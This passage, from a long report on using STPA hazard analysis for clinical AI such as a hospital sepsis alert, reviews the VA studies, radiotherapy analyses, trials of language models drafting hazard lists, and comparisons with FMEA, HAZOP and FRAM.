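Faults are harder to find in machine learning models than in fixed rules. The VA's team can test a fixed rule by entering a record that should trigger it. A sepsis model has no written rule for each patient, so the hospital can detect a decline only by measuring results across many patients. The VA's remedy for a forgotten rationale is to link a rule to the guideline behind it. For a model, staff would instead need to record its intended use, its training data and the reasons for its threshold.

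The study's staffing figures are the part that applies least to clinical AI. A hospital might have only a dozen AI models, but one model could take more work to monitor than hundreds of simple rules. The study also doesn't cover how developers choose training data or how a model's performance drifts, so a team analysing clinical AI would have to add UCAs for these.

The study is good evidence that analysts can apply STPA to a large health system and produce findings its staff consider plausible. Leveson and colleagues report that VA experts reviewed the findings and made that judgement. But a plausible cause may be rare or unimportant. Nobody in the study measured whether acting on the findings made patients safer, so the claim that the improvements "would significantly increase safety" is a prediction.

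The study also comes from people with a stake in the method. Leveson created STPA, and Thomas developed the approach to scenarios that the study used. Since many of the causes came from interviews, it is unclear how much STPA revealed and how much it organised what staff already knew. An independent team could test this by interviewing the same staff without using STPA and comparing the causes they find with those in the study.

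### The Inspector General's reviews of AI tools

Later reviews of generative AI at the VA provide a partial check on the findings. The VA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, examined two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which staff may use with patient information. Its January memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI.

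The full report, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. Staff had shared 135 prompts through an internal app, and inspectors classed 79 of them as clinical, mostly for writing notes. The VA had applied safeguards such as pre-launch testing and ongoing monitoring to another tool, Ambient AI Scribe, which drafts notes from recorded visits. It had not applied them to the chat tools, although many of the prompts did a similar job. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, but inspectors rejected the comparison because the tools write new text, which staff can copy into a patient's record.

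Feedback was missing here too. The VA's patient safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and inspectors found none that mentioned AI. This is weak evidence that AI was safe, because the system had no category for AI and the VA could not identify records written with AI's help. A safety manager might record a delayed diagnosis without knowing that a chat tool had left a symptom out of the notes.

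Responsibility was also unclear. Two small teams coordinated the department's AI work in health care without a formal governance relationship, and they did not involve its National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the chat tools. One AI leader told the VA Office of Inspector General that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which is close to the policy that Leveson and colleagues warn against. The leader had a reason, since federal policy told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI, but the same policy also required safeguards in proportion to the risk.

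These findings suggest that missing feedback and unclear responsibility are not limited to systems with fixed rules. But they come from the same department, so they don't show that other hospitals have the same problems. The inspectors used interviews and documents, not STPA, to reach them.

In May 2026, in its response to the VA Office of Inspector General, the department's health service agreed to consider extending the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools and to include AI in its patient safety programmes. It agreed "in principle" to define which clinical uses of the tools are allowed and who oversees them. The target date for all three is April 2027. The Center for Patient Safety now has a seat on an AI oversight subcommittee, and it plans to add an AI category to the reporting system and train staff to recognise AI-related events. The new category will help only when staff know that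 AI played a part, so the VA also needs a way to mark notes its chat tools helped write.

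## The expertise and time an analysis takes

STPA's own developers worked on the Veterans Affairs study, and they still ran out of time before they could analyse the vendor, the administrators and the regulators. An ordinary hospital has no such specialists. Before it plans an STPA of its sepsis alert, it needs to know who must take part and for how many hours. The best figures come from radiotherapy, where physicists have used STPA on new treatment machines, rather than from clinical AI.

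### Five kinds of knowledge

An STPA of clinical AI needs five kinds of knowledge, and one person is unlikely to have them all. For each kind, the table shows which step of the analysis is weakened most without it, using the constructed hospital as an example.

| Knowledge | Who might have it | Step that suffers most | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **STPA** | A trained facilitator | All four, starting with losses and hazards | The team lists automation bias as a hazard and stops looking for other causes of late treatment. |
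| **Clinical work** | Ward nurses and doctors, including night staff | Unsafe control actions | Nobody asks whether a ward can screen by hand before the committee suspends the alert. |
| **The AI tool and its data** | The vendor's developers, a hospital data scientist | Loss scenarios | Nobody knows that the training data included blood culture orders, so the team can't explain why the alert stays silent. |
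| **Human factors** | A human factors engineer or psychologist | Loss scenarios | The team puts the doctor's 3 a.m. decision down to "human error". |
| **The organisation and its law** | Managers, complaints staff, lawyers | Control structure | The team assumes that reports of false alarms reach the committee. |

Even talented engineers need training in STPA. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. The engineers were experienced and highly educated, but the sponsor was not getting the results it expected. The auditors checked the work against 70 items based on SAE's STPA standard, 68 of which applied. The team had fully addressed none of the 68, mostly addressed one, partly addressed ten and left 57 unaddressed. The engineers used STPA's vocabulary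 but skipped most of its activities.

The team had no facilitator, no formal training and no plan for reviewing the work. Thomas and Young recommend two to five days of training, followed by a first project with a facilitator. They report that a US Air Force team took these steps and applied STPA in one to two weeks before a flight test of an aircraft flown by AI. The low scores are partly unfair, because SAE published its standard only in March 2025. Thomas and Young both work professionally with STPA. One audit also can't show that training would have made the project succeed.

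Even with the right people on a team, they can misunderstand one another. Harrington describes an STPA of over-the-counter diagnostic tests in the United States. Its first hazard was originally that patients receive "insufficient care". Physicians objected that this could include a patient who died of a disease with no known treatment, so the analysts changed it to care below "the acceptable standard", nearly the wording used in the Veterans Affairs study. An engineer may find this phrase vague, but to the physicians it meant care in line with current medical guidance.

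### Two radiotherapy studies

*A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) examines a radiotherapy machine that takes X-ray images every few seconds during treatment and adjusts the beam to follow the tumour. Four medical physicists from outside the department led the analysis. The clinical team was mainly two medical physicists and two radiation therapists (the staff who deliver the treatment). It brought in doctors and others when necessary.

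The two teams chose the losses and hazards together. The outside physicists then drew the control structure and wrote most of the UCAs and scenarios, which the clinical team reviewed. Both teams worked on the remedies, but the clinical team was responsible for implementing them.

The analysis identified 108 UCAs from 21 control actions and produced 595 scenarios. There were too many scenarios to pursue, so the clinical team rated each from 1 to 10 for how interesting it was. A scenario was interesting if existing checks did not cover it, if it was new or specific to motion tracking, or if it would be hard to prevent. The teams pursued 61 scenarios. In one, a radiation therapist leaves the tracking settings unchanged because she believes the defaults suit every patient. The proposed remedies included testing how the settings affect tracking and giving staff a quick reference guide.

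Hindmarsh and colleagues estimate that a similar analysis would take an experienced team 200 to 250 person-hours, or five to six weeks of full-time work for one person. They do not offer their own timetable as a guide, because this was only the outside team's second STPA, the physicists had to learn two software packages, and the clinicians had little time. Drawing the control structure and writing scenarios took the longest.

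This estimate is probably too low for the sepsis alert. The constructed hospital's control structure has about 20 control actions, close to the 21 in the tomotherapy study, but their controllers are in four organisations: the hospital, the vendor, the accreditor and the regulator. Hindmarsh and colleagues stayed within one department and treated the vendor's software as a black box, so they did not have to find out how a vendor or a regulator makes decisions.

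Their way of choosing scenarios also has a weakness, which they acknowledge. Staff were most interested in problems they had recently met or areas where they thought existing checks were weak. A rare but fatal scenario could get a low rating because nobody on the team had come across it. To avoid this, a hospital could rank scenarios by the losses they lead to before asking staff which ones interest them.

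In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) analyzed Ethos, a system that creates a new treatment plan from a scan taken at each session. They did the analysis in-house at Massachusetts General Hospital with a team of four physicists, a physics resident and two dosimetrists, who plan radiation doses. Doctors and radiation therapists commented on workflows and safety concerns but were not on the team.

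| | Tomotherapy (Hindmarsh and colleagues) | Ethos (Foote and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who led** | Four physicists from outside the department | Four physicists, a physics resident and two dosimetrists from the hospital |
| **Role of other staff** | Helped set the aims, reviewed the results, rated the scenarios | Gave feedback on workflows and safety |
| **Control actions** | 21 | 119 |
| **Unsafe control actions** | 108 | 496 |
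| **Selected for action** | 61 scenarios | 239 UCAs that existing checks might miss |
| **Effort** | 200–250 hours (estimate for an experienced team) | A one-hour meeting each month for a year, plus several hours per person between meetings |

If all seven members of the Ethos team attended every meeting and "several hours" means three, the analysis took just over 300 person-hours. The two studies' counts of unsafe control actions are not comparable, because Foote and colleagues divided the work into much smaller steps.

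Working in-house let the Ethos team change procedures as it learned. For example, a physicist now leads a short team meeting before each adaptive treatment. But the hospital was treating its first Ethos patients during the analysis, so Foote and colleagues could not measure whether the changes reduced errors.

Their list of causes is less helpful. They sorted the causes into 12 categories so that they could be counted. The most common were distraction or accidental omission (20%), rushing (17%) and poor or missing training (16%). Others included "complacency" and "intentional violation". These categories don't show why a therapist was rushing, or why skipping a step seemed sensible. The most common remedy was to require trained staff, which does little to help trained staff who have too much to do.

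### Clinicians' patience

In 2018, systems engineers, clinicians and health researchers published an STPA of opioid prescribing at an urban primary care clinic. They identified two losses, 10 hazards and 49 UCAs, and proposed 16 improvements to the clinic's technology and working practices. The case is one of the few that report what clinicians thought of the method, although it involved no AI.

The clinicians generally found STPA somewhat overwhelming. It took a lot of time, produced a lot of information and did not fit the simpler, linear way they usually thought about causes. Some of those involved also expected that a few of the improvements would be hard to make without strong support from senior management.

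This is a good reason to divide the work as Hindmarsh and colleagues did, with trained analysts writing and clinicians reviewing. But someone still has to ask the clinicians the right questions. A ward nurse who receives a spreadsheet of 595 scenarios may not notice that the one she worries about is missing.

### Analysts without human factors training

Harrington writes that engineers need training to spot human factors problems, although they often think being human is enough. She points out that many engineering degrees do not require any human factors courses. Safety analyses that include people also tend to consider only the operator, so they overlook the pressures on managers and regulators.

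To help analysts without this training, Harrington wrote 113 scenario templates based on human factors research. The templates follow Thomas's four classes, with 46 for unsafe controller behaviour, 33 for the feedback path, and 17 each for the control path and the controlled process. The analyst fills in a template with the details of a UCA and asks people who know the system whether the resulting scenario is plausible.

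In one template, a controller gets no report of a problem because the people who could send it expect to be disciplined. Suppose a nurse in the constructed hospital reported a missed sepsis case last year, and her manager blamed "user error" and sent her for retraining. Her colleagues have since stopped reporting. An analyst without human factors training might write "nurses do not report missed cases" and recommend a reminder, which would not address the nurses' fear of being disciplined.

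Harrington tried the templates on one UCA from the over-the-counter test study: the FDA acts too late against a manufacturer whose device has given a series of wrong results. The original analysts had found six scenarios, and she added 11. In one of hers, patients who need a particular result share tricks for getting it. The FDA doesn't notice because it has no feedback on how people use the tests at home.

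Harrington accepts that this was not a rigorous test. She knew what the first analysis contained, and anyone who returns to an unsafe control action with more time might find more scenarios. She suggests giving two similar groups the same system, one with the templates and one without. Outside experts could also usefully judge how many of the extra scenarios matter.

The templates also take time to use. Applying all 113 to each of the 108 UCAs in the tomotherapy study would produce 12,204 prompts. Reading them at one minute each would take about 203 hours, roughly doubling the estimated length of the analysis. Harrington recognises that the number could be overwhelming and proposes software that filters out irrelevant templates. Until that software exists, a hospital could apply the templates only to its most serious UCAs, such as a doctor failing to treat sepsis when the alert is silent.

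### Mapping with people outside the organisation

Patients' representatives and complaints staff may know things about oversight that engineers and clinicians don't. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a study from TU Delft in the Netherlands, tested a way to involve such people without teaching them the whole method. It examined Avola, software that helps a city's caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola uses fixed legal rules and has no clinical role. The city describes it in an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms the city uses.

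De Troya and colleagues involved eight people in their STPA analysis: four municipal staff, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman's office (which mediates between citizens and the city), and two staff from civil society organisations. Six of them attended three-hour workshops, where they wrote corrections and questions on a draft map of the system. Because STPA is complex, the team asked participants to help only with the control structure and completed the other steps itself.

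Each group noticed different things:

- **Municipal staff** added the political bodies that approve the software and the register.
- **Civil society staff** added more ways to complain, and asked whether the city's risk assessments applied to the version of Avola in use.
- **Ombudsman staff** added organisations that support citizens, but contributed least and doubted that mapping suited their work. One said that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

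Some of the questions led to scenarios. For example, a participant from a civil society organisation could not tell from the register how the city handled complaints. The researchers then found that the city did not track Avola's errors, which its rights assessment called "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". If staff handle each complaint separately, nobody may notice that the same fault caused several of them. A hospital could have the same problem with complaints about missed sepsis.

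De Troya and colleagues say the register alone would not have revealed these hazards. This is true, but some of the evidence came from interviews and documents, so it is hard to tell how much the workshops contributed. No developers, caseworkers or benefit claimants took part.

The study also shows why the team still needs someone who knows STPA well. It lists caseworkers' automation bias as a sub-hazard, which treats a cause as a hazard. One of its UCAs, "Citizen unable to contest Avola via complaints procedure", describes an outcome instead of anyone's decision. A better version would be "The city closes a complaint when the same error affects other citizens."

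### Language models as assistants

Language models can write long lists quickly, so they are an obvious choice for drafting UCAs and scenarios. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) reported hearing of teams already using ChatGPT to perform STPA on safety-critical systems, but he could find no careful studies of its strengths and limits. Researchers have since published several tests.

Language models make many errors in hazard analysis. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts needed to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested models on a different method, the hazard and operability study, which looks for ways an industrial process could depart from its design. Between 19% and 37% of the models' scenarios were semantically valid.

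If half of a list of 108 UCAs needs correcting, an expert has to read all 108 to find the 54 that are wrong. Reviewing the list also won't reveal the UCAs that the model left out.

In *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (2025), Kaya, Bovell and Sujan asked ChatGPT and Gemini to carry out an STPA without human help. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers, but neither model used systems thinking or followed up on its earlier outputs. This is a serious weakness because each step of STPA builds on the one before.

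Models may do better with a narrower task. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) had them go through a checklist for each control action, asking what would happen if it were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. The paper judged the models effective at this, with practitioners reviewing the results, but based that judgement on a worked example rather than a measured error rate.

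Asking a model for more items can make its list less accurate. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) used STPA to test how completely a model extracts information. It measured *recall*, the share of the correct items that the model finds, and *precision*, the share of the model's items that are correct. Precision fell steadily as the researchers added extraction queries, but separate queries that checked each item removed many of the incorrect ones. A hospital could copy this procedure, but it couldn't calculate recall because it wouldn't have a complete list of the correct items.

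A tool built around a language model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's quality. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool. The hazards included unlogged model calls, results that mix different model versions without anyone noticing, and reports released with known errors. A hospital using such a tool should record which model produced each entry and who checked it.

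Developers have since released newer models, so today's error rates may be much lower. Some of the test systems were also very different from a ward. Thomas used a generic satellite, while *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a car's emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. A hospital could run its own trial by having staff write the UCAs for one control action, asking a model to do the same, and comparing the lists. Staff should write theirs first, so that the model's answers don't influence them. Even a very good model can't account for nurses sending reports of false alarms to the IT help desk unless someone includes that information in the prompt.

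### A hospital without a safety engineer

A hospital without a safety engineer can still use STPA if it narrows the analysis, shares it with other hospitals, or requires the vendor to provide an analysis.

The hospital could start by analysing only the committee's decisions to suspend, restrict, retune or reinstate the alert. The tomotherapy estimate works out at about 10 to 12 hours per control action, so these four would take 40 to 50 hours, plus training. The actual time would probably be longer, because the team needs to understand much of the control structure to analyse even one decision. The PHASE guideline could be a simpler starting point.

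Limiting the analysis to the software would be a mistake. In the tomotherapy study, 34 of the 61 scenarios worth pursuing involved control actions outside the motion tracking that had prompted the analysis. Hindmarsh and colleagues recommend reducing the work another way, by listing only losses that are truly unacceptable. They had included mental distress to patients or staff as a hazard, so even minor problems that might upset someone counted. The constructed hospital can expect similar extra work because it listed burnout as a loss.

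Hundreds of hospitals may use the same alert, as they do with Epic's model, and they can share an analysis rather than each start from nothing. Hindmarsh and colleagues suggest using an existing STPA as a template. A hospital's team would confirm the losses and hazards, check that the control structure fits, keep the UCAs that still apply, and then update the scenarios. Hindmarsh and colleagues also think an experienced facilitator could guide the team remotely, but they warn that one department's priorities do not carry over to others. A hospital with no pharmacist at night would have different reasons for late antibiotics from one with a pharmacist always on duty.

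Thomas and Young note that a contract can refer to SAE's standard, so a hospital could require the vendor to supply a compliant STPA as a condition of purchase. Several hospitals buying together would have more bargaining power. The vendor is the best source on the training data and updates, but it has an interest in finding few faults with its product and may know little about the wards. The hospital should ask for the full list of unsafe control actions and scenarios, including what the vendor assumes about staff and patients, and have nurses and doctors check those assumptions. The hospital still has to analyse its own committee's decisions.

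Whichever option it chooses, the hospital will have to keep the analysis up to date. Hindmarsh and colleagues suggest checking the control structure once a year and, if nothing has changed, reviewing the scenarios and remedies. A sepsis alert can change more often, so the hospital should also review the affected parts of the analysis whenever the committee accepts an update or changes the threshold.

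## Comparison with other methods and the limits of STPA

A hospital about to spend 200 hours or more on an STPA should first ask whether another method would find the same problems with less effort. Among the well-known alternatives, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the steps of a process, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) from what flows between its parts, and the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) from how people normally do their work.

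### One missed patient

Suppose the laboratory in the constructed hospital gives its lactate test a new code. High lactate in the blood is a warning sign in sepsis. The sepsis software still looks for the old code, finds no result and assumes the level is normal. A woman with high lactate therefore scores 16 instead of 24. The threshold is 20, so no alert appears, and nobody treats her for sepsis until the next morning.

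An FMEA team would list the steps between the blood test and the treatment and ask how each could fail, why, and with what effect. It would then score each failure from 1 to 10 for occurrence (O), severity (S) and difficulty of detection (D), and multiply the scores:

risk priority number = O × S × D

The team would probably list "software does not receive a laboratory result" but might give it low priority. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) presents an invented FMEA of AI that reads medical images. In it, "wrong data format" scores 1 × 6 × 1 = 6 because it is rated as rare and easy to detect, while a model that is not robust scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240.

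The change to the lactate code is a format problem that nobody notices. If the hospital's team scored it 1 × 8 × 10 = 80, it would fall below 100, the most common fixed cut-off among the studies in Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*. Some of those studies also used a rule that any failure with a severity above 7 required action, which would have caught it. Occurrence is also hard to score, because the failure affects no patients before the code changes and every patient who has the test afterwards.

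A HAZOP team divides a process into parts and uses guide words, such as "no", "more" and "late", to look for departures from what the designers intended. The method comes from the chemical industry, where the flows are liquids and gases, but software analysts apply similar words to flows of information. Applying "omission" to the flow of laboratory results would lead the team straight to the missing lactate. But the team can apply guide words only to flows it has drawn. A diagram of ward care would not show the laboratory's notice to the vendor that a code is about to change, so the team would not ask what happens if nobody sends it.

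Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, developed FRAM. A team using it describes each activity by its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing, then asks how ordinary variation in several activities could combine to cause harm, even if none of them fails. In the constructed hospital, the team might learn that a laboratory technician always phones a friend in the IT department before changing a code, and that the friend checks the alert. The friend was on leave that week. The team might also learn that nurses usually read lactate results themselves but rely on the alert on busy nights. Neither habit appears in any procedure. FRAM is a less direct way to identify who should have prevented the problem, because it does not start from a list of constraints and the people responsible for them.

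With STPA, the team would reach the lactate code in the fourth step, when it asked why the doctor had no sign of sepsis. It would also find that nobody has a duty to warn the committee or the vendor before a code changes. However, the team's earlier control structure has no row for the laboratory, so the third step would miss the unsafe control action in which the laboratory changes a code to one the sepsis software cannot read. The team would hear about the phone call only if somebody happened to mention it.

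### Clinical AI under FMEA and HAZOP

A variant of HAZOP has led developers to change a clinical AI model. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) analysed software that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The software was trained on past patients' records using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward. It earned a reward when a patient survived.

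The team had two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers. They first drew the workflow, in which the doctor chooses a dose, sees the software's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. Asking for the doctor's choice first would let researchers measure how far the software changes it. The team used four guide words (omission, commission, late and incorrect) to identify six hazards in giving vasopressors. They left out a fifth, "early", because researchers still disagree about whether earlier vasopressors help.

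One hazard was a sudden change from one dose to the next, which can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure. Working backwards through the workflow, the team found 19 possible causes, including a kinked line, a nurse's calculation error, a doctor who accepts bad advice because of automation bias, and an overly crude reward. Five concerned the input data, such as incorrect test results or a value in the wrong unit, so this analysis could also have uncovered a changed laboratory code as a cause. Jia and colleagues concentrated on five other causes in the model itself.

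They then measured the hazard in the records of 2,160 patients. Doctors had made a very large dose change at least once for 3% of them. The original model would have done so for 35%, and a modified version for 8%. None of the STPA studies described earlier measured an improvement like this, but it was measured only on old records. Nobody treated patients with the modified model, and doctors' past decisions may not be the best standard. The analysis also does not cover decisions made beyond the bedside, such as those of a hospital committee or a regulator.

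FMEA is more common than STPA for AI in radiotherapy. The review by Hindmarsh and colleagues includes two FMEAs of the Radiation Planning Assistant, which automates parts of treatment planning. One, from 2019, lists 68 failure modes and classes 37 as high-risk. The other, from 2022, lists 290 and classes 21 as high-risk, counting only those specific to the tool. The two teams used different cut-offs and may have studied different versions, so neither list is necessarily wrong. But a hospital that read only one would get a very different idea of how many serious problems the tool has, depending on which list it read.

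### What the comparisons found

Radiotherapy offers the best comparisons because its physicists have used these methods for almost two decades. Hindmarsh and colleagues found 62 studies of X-ray treatment in a search up to July 2024. Three-quarters used FMEA, another 10% used a method derived from it, and six used STPA. Their own STPA of tomotherapy came out later. In *Safety-III* (2026), Leveson finds it surprising that health care is taking up FMEA while other industries are phasing it out, though she gives no figures for the phasing out.

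The review can't show which method works better because it found too little overlap between studies to compare their results. The studies cover different machines and divide the work differently. Many also publish only part of their analysis, and the review's first recommendation is that researchers release all of it.

Direct comparisons are more useful. In one study from the review, Pawlicki and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to radiosurgery, which delivers high doses of radiation to a small target. *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment* (Yamaguchi and Thomas, 2019) applied STPA to TomoTherapy, a machine that treats patients with a rotating beam, and compared the analysis with an FMEA that an Italian team had published earlier. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) is the most careful comparison, although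 it did not test STPA. It tested a version of FMEA for health care against the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator asks a group what would happen if each step went wrong.

| Setting | First method | Second method | Found by one method alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Radiosurgery, 2016** | FMEA: 132 failure modes | STPA: 83 UCAs, 472 scenarios | No figure in the review |
| **TomoTherapy, 2019** | FMEA: 104 failure modes | STPA: 99 UCAs, 10 scenarios | Not counted |
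| **Anticoagulation clinic, 2014** | Healthcare FMEA: 72 risks | SWIFT: 61 risks | 42 by FMEA, 33 by SWIFT |

Yamaguchi and Thomas conclude that STPA finds a larger set of causes, and their main example is persuasive. The FMEA had identified treatment of the wrong patient as a risk and gave the cause as "lack of attention". The STPA gave five scenarios for the same event:

- The patient mishears a similar name, or the intercom is connected to the wrong room.
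- The patient can't hear the question or doesn't speak the operator's language.
- Nobody tells the operator about a late change to the schedule.
- The operator believes that someone else has already checked the patient's identity.
- The intercom is broken.

These scenarios suggest better remedies than telling staff to pay attention. For example, the machine could stay locked until somebody scans a wristband that matches the treatment file.

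However, the comparison is a weak test of the two methods. The Italian team had concentrated on human error, so its FMEA unsurprisingly covers little about software. Yamaguchi and Thomas worked later and could read the FMEA's results. They sorted both sets of findings into broad categories but did not match them one by one, so nobody can tell how many of the FMEA's failure modes the STPA missed. They also compared their results with 74 failure modes, although they had earlier given the total as 104. The lower figure seems to leave out the 30 from the delivery of treatment, the stage their main example comes from.

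Potts and colleagues avoided several of these problems. Their clinic monitored patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They ran an FMEA workshop and a SWIFT workshop on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same description of the clinic's work. Each workshop had five participants from the same mix of jobs. The FMEA workshop lasted six hours and the SWIFT workshop two.

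In both the FMEA and the SWIFT workshop, more than half the risks found had no match in the other. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated most serious had a full match in the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all. The study can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people and the time they had, but both methods are supposed to be systematic enough to overcome such differences.

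The overlap also allows an estimate of how many risks both workshops missed. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If two groups find *a* and *b* risks, and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is:

(*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

Potts and colleagues counted partial matches as half, which makes *m* about 23. The estimate is (73 × 62) / 24 − 1 ≈ 188, which they report as 190. The two workshops together found about 110 risks, so they missed about 80. The true number may be higher, because the formula assumes that every risk is equally easy to find. If both groups readily found the obvious risks, their lists would overlap more than this assumption implies, and the estimate would be too low.

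### No probabilities

Suppose the hospital's board can afford to test the sepsis software before every laboratory change or to train night doctors not to trust a silent alert, but not both. STPA identifies both problems but gives no probability for either, so the board can't work out which measure would prevent more missed cases.

This objection is correct, but FMEA's scores are a poor answer to it. They usually come from the team's judgement. Potts and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two FMEA teams analysed the same hospital process and rated the severity of the same risks differently. Hindmarsh and colleagues warn against comparing risk priority numbers between hospitals. Multiplying the ratings is also a problem, because it gives a rare failure that kills a patient (1 × 10 × 3) the same score as a constant nuisance (10 × 1 × 3).

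Leveson calls the accuracy of calculated probabilities controversial for complex systems, and her approach puts little emphasis on them. That is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it doesn't help the board choose between the two problems. Ranking them by loss doesn't help either, since both can kill a patient. The hospital would do better to use its own data, with STPA as the guide to what it should measure. It can count how often the laboratory changes a code and how many cases the alert missed after the last change, and it can use simulated patients to see how often doctors are misled.

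### No test of completeness

The evidence supports this objection too. Even if the four types of unsafe control action are complete, a team may still miss some contexts and causes. Masci, Zhang and colleagues (2017) extended STPA with a fuller set of causal categories for the user interfaces of medical devices, which suggests that the usual prompts were not enough for that purpose.

STPA's defenders can fairly reply that no rival passes such a test. In the anticoagulation clinic, both workshops largely missed communication with other services, such as family doctors, which earlier investigations had identified as a central problem. The description of the clinic's work covered only what the clinic controlled. One group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it didn't fit the FMEA's structure. A control structure that included family doctors and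 patients might have prompted the teams to consider both issues, but their inclusion would depend on where the team drew the boundary, as it does with any method.

A hospital could estimate how many UCAs its STPA has missed by using the capture-recapture formula, which is also used to estimate fish populations. Suppose two teams separately analyse the committee's decision to suspend the alert. One finds 20 UCAs and the other finds 16, with 10 found by both. The estimated total is (21 × 17) / 11 − 1 ≈ 31. The teams have found 26 between them, which suggests that about five are missing. The estimate is rough, but the hospital could use it to decide whether to keep looking.

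### Two teams, two results

If two teams can analyse the same alert and produce different lists, a regulator or a board can't be sure how much of either list reflects the alert and how much reflects the team. In the earlier study, the two FMEA teams described the process in similar ways but identified only a few of the same risks. The workshops in the anticoagulation clinic also suggest that the results depend on the team.

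None of these tests used STPA, so they make the objection plausible but don't prove it. STPA leaves room for the same kind of disagreement because its analysts choose the losses, set the system boundary and decide whether an alarm is a command or feedback, and each choice changes the list of unsafe control actions. The SAE standard may reduce these differences, and two teams can trace their findings back to the losses to see where their analyses diverged.

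Running the two-team trial on the committee's decision to suspend the alert would measure how much the teams agree as well as how much they missed. The tomotherapy study implies 10 to 12 hours per control action, so the trial would take 20 to 24 hours across both teams, plus training. That is a small effort compared with the risk of relying for years on an analysis that another team might not reproduce.

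Some variation is also useful, because a hospital that merged two teams' lists would have a longer list than either team produced alone. Potts and colleagues expect variation from any method that depends on judgement, and they recommend combining several methods with incident investigations and staff interviews.

### Hazards found and patients protected

Researchers usually compare hazard analysis methods by counting findings. A longer list helps patients only if it contains real dangers that the hospital didn't already control and somebody acts on them. The 99 UCAs from the TomoTherapy study could include dozens that existing checks already prevent.

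The radiotherapy review gives a further reason for caution. The most common recommendations in its 62 studies were new or changed procedures (62% of studies), extra checks (54%) and training (44%). Very few studies proposed redesigning the process to remove the source of a failure, and none discussed dropping a safeguard that the analysis had shown to be unimportant. Most recommendations therefore gave departments more work. On a busy ward, every added check takes time from other patients, which is a hazard (H-3) in the constructed hospital's analysis. This problem applies to hazard analysis in general rather than to STPA alone, as most of the studies used FMEA.

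Hindmarsh and colleagues suggest that departments add checks because that is quicker than redesign, and because they often can't change the vendor's hardware or software. For example, the hospital can check the lactate code after every laboratory change, but only the vendor can make the software raise an error instead of assuming a normal result.

Leveson points to aviation, where accident rates have fallen to very low levels. Aviation shows that designing a whole system for safety can work, but its success rests on regulation, training, incident reporting and decades of better engineering, so it can't show what STPA contributes. She also calls her approach a "promising and proven way" to reduce harm to patients. The health care applications she cites, many of them workshop presentations or theses, show that people can use the method but don't establish that patients benefit.

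The most important open question about STPA is whether it makes patients safer. Potts and colleagues explain that this is hard to answer for any such method because a hospital that analyses its hazards usually changes other things at the same time. To address this, a group of hospitals could start their analyses on different, randomly chosen dates. Researchers could then compare delays in sepsis treatment before and after each start, using the hospitals still waiting as controls.

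### Evidence from the developers

Claims that STPA is better than FMEA tend to come from the people who developed STPA. Thomas co-wrote the TomoTherapy comparison, and Leveson helped direct the research. Leveson also co-wrote the radiosurgery study. Developers have good reason to run the first studies because they know their method best. But they are also more likely to choose examples that suit it, and their skill may produce results that an ordinary hospital team couldn't match.

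The Dutch sepsis study, the radiotherapy team in Boston and the tomotherapy analysis by Hindmarsh and colleagues all show that STPA can be useful to teams without Leveson or Thomas. But none of these teams compared it with another method under equal conditions, so the claim that STPA finds more than other methods still rests mainly on its developers' work. Present evidence better supports the more modest claim in the radiotherapy review, which neither Leveson nor Thomas wrote, that FMEA and STPA address different aspects of risk and can find different causes and remedies.

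### Staff who adapt and share authority

A method based on control may suit engineered systems, such as aircraft, better than hospitals. Hospital staff improvise constantly, and senior doctors, nurses, managers and outside suppliers share authority in ways that no diagram fully captures.

Hollnagel's "Safety-II" is the best-known alternative. He defines safety as having as many things as possible go right, in contrast to "Safety-I", which defines it as having as few things as possible go wrong. Safety-II treats people as a resource that makes a system flexible, and variation in how they work as inevitable and often useful. It holds that an investigator should first understand how work normally succeeds, then ask how ordinary variation could lead to a loss of control. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) applies this approach.

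Leveson rejects both labels and uses "Safety-III" for her own systems approach, which includes STPA. She makes four main arguments:

- "Things that go right" is too vague. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota and release toxic waste on the same day, so more success doesn't mean less harm.
- Safety-I describes nobody. Hospitals didn't wait for an outbreak before they introduced infection control.
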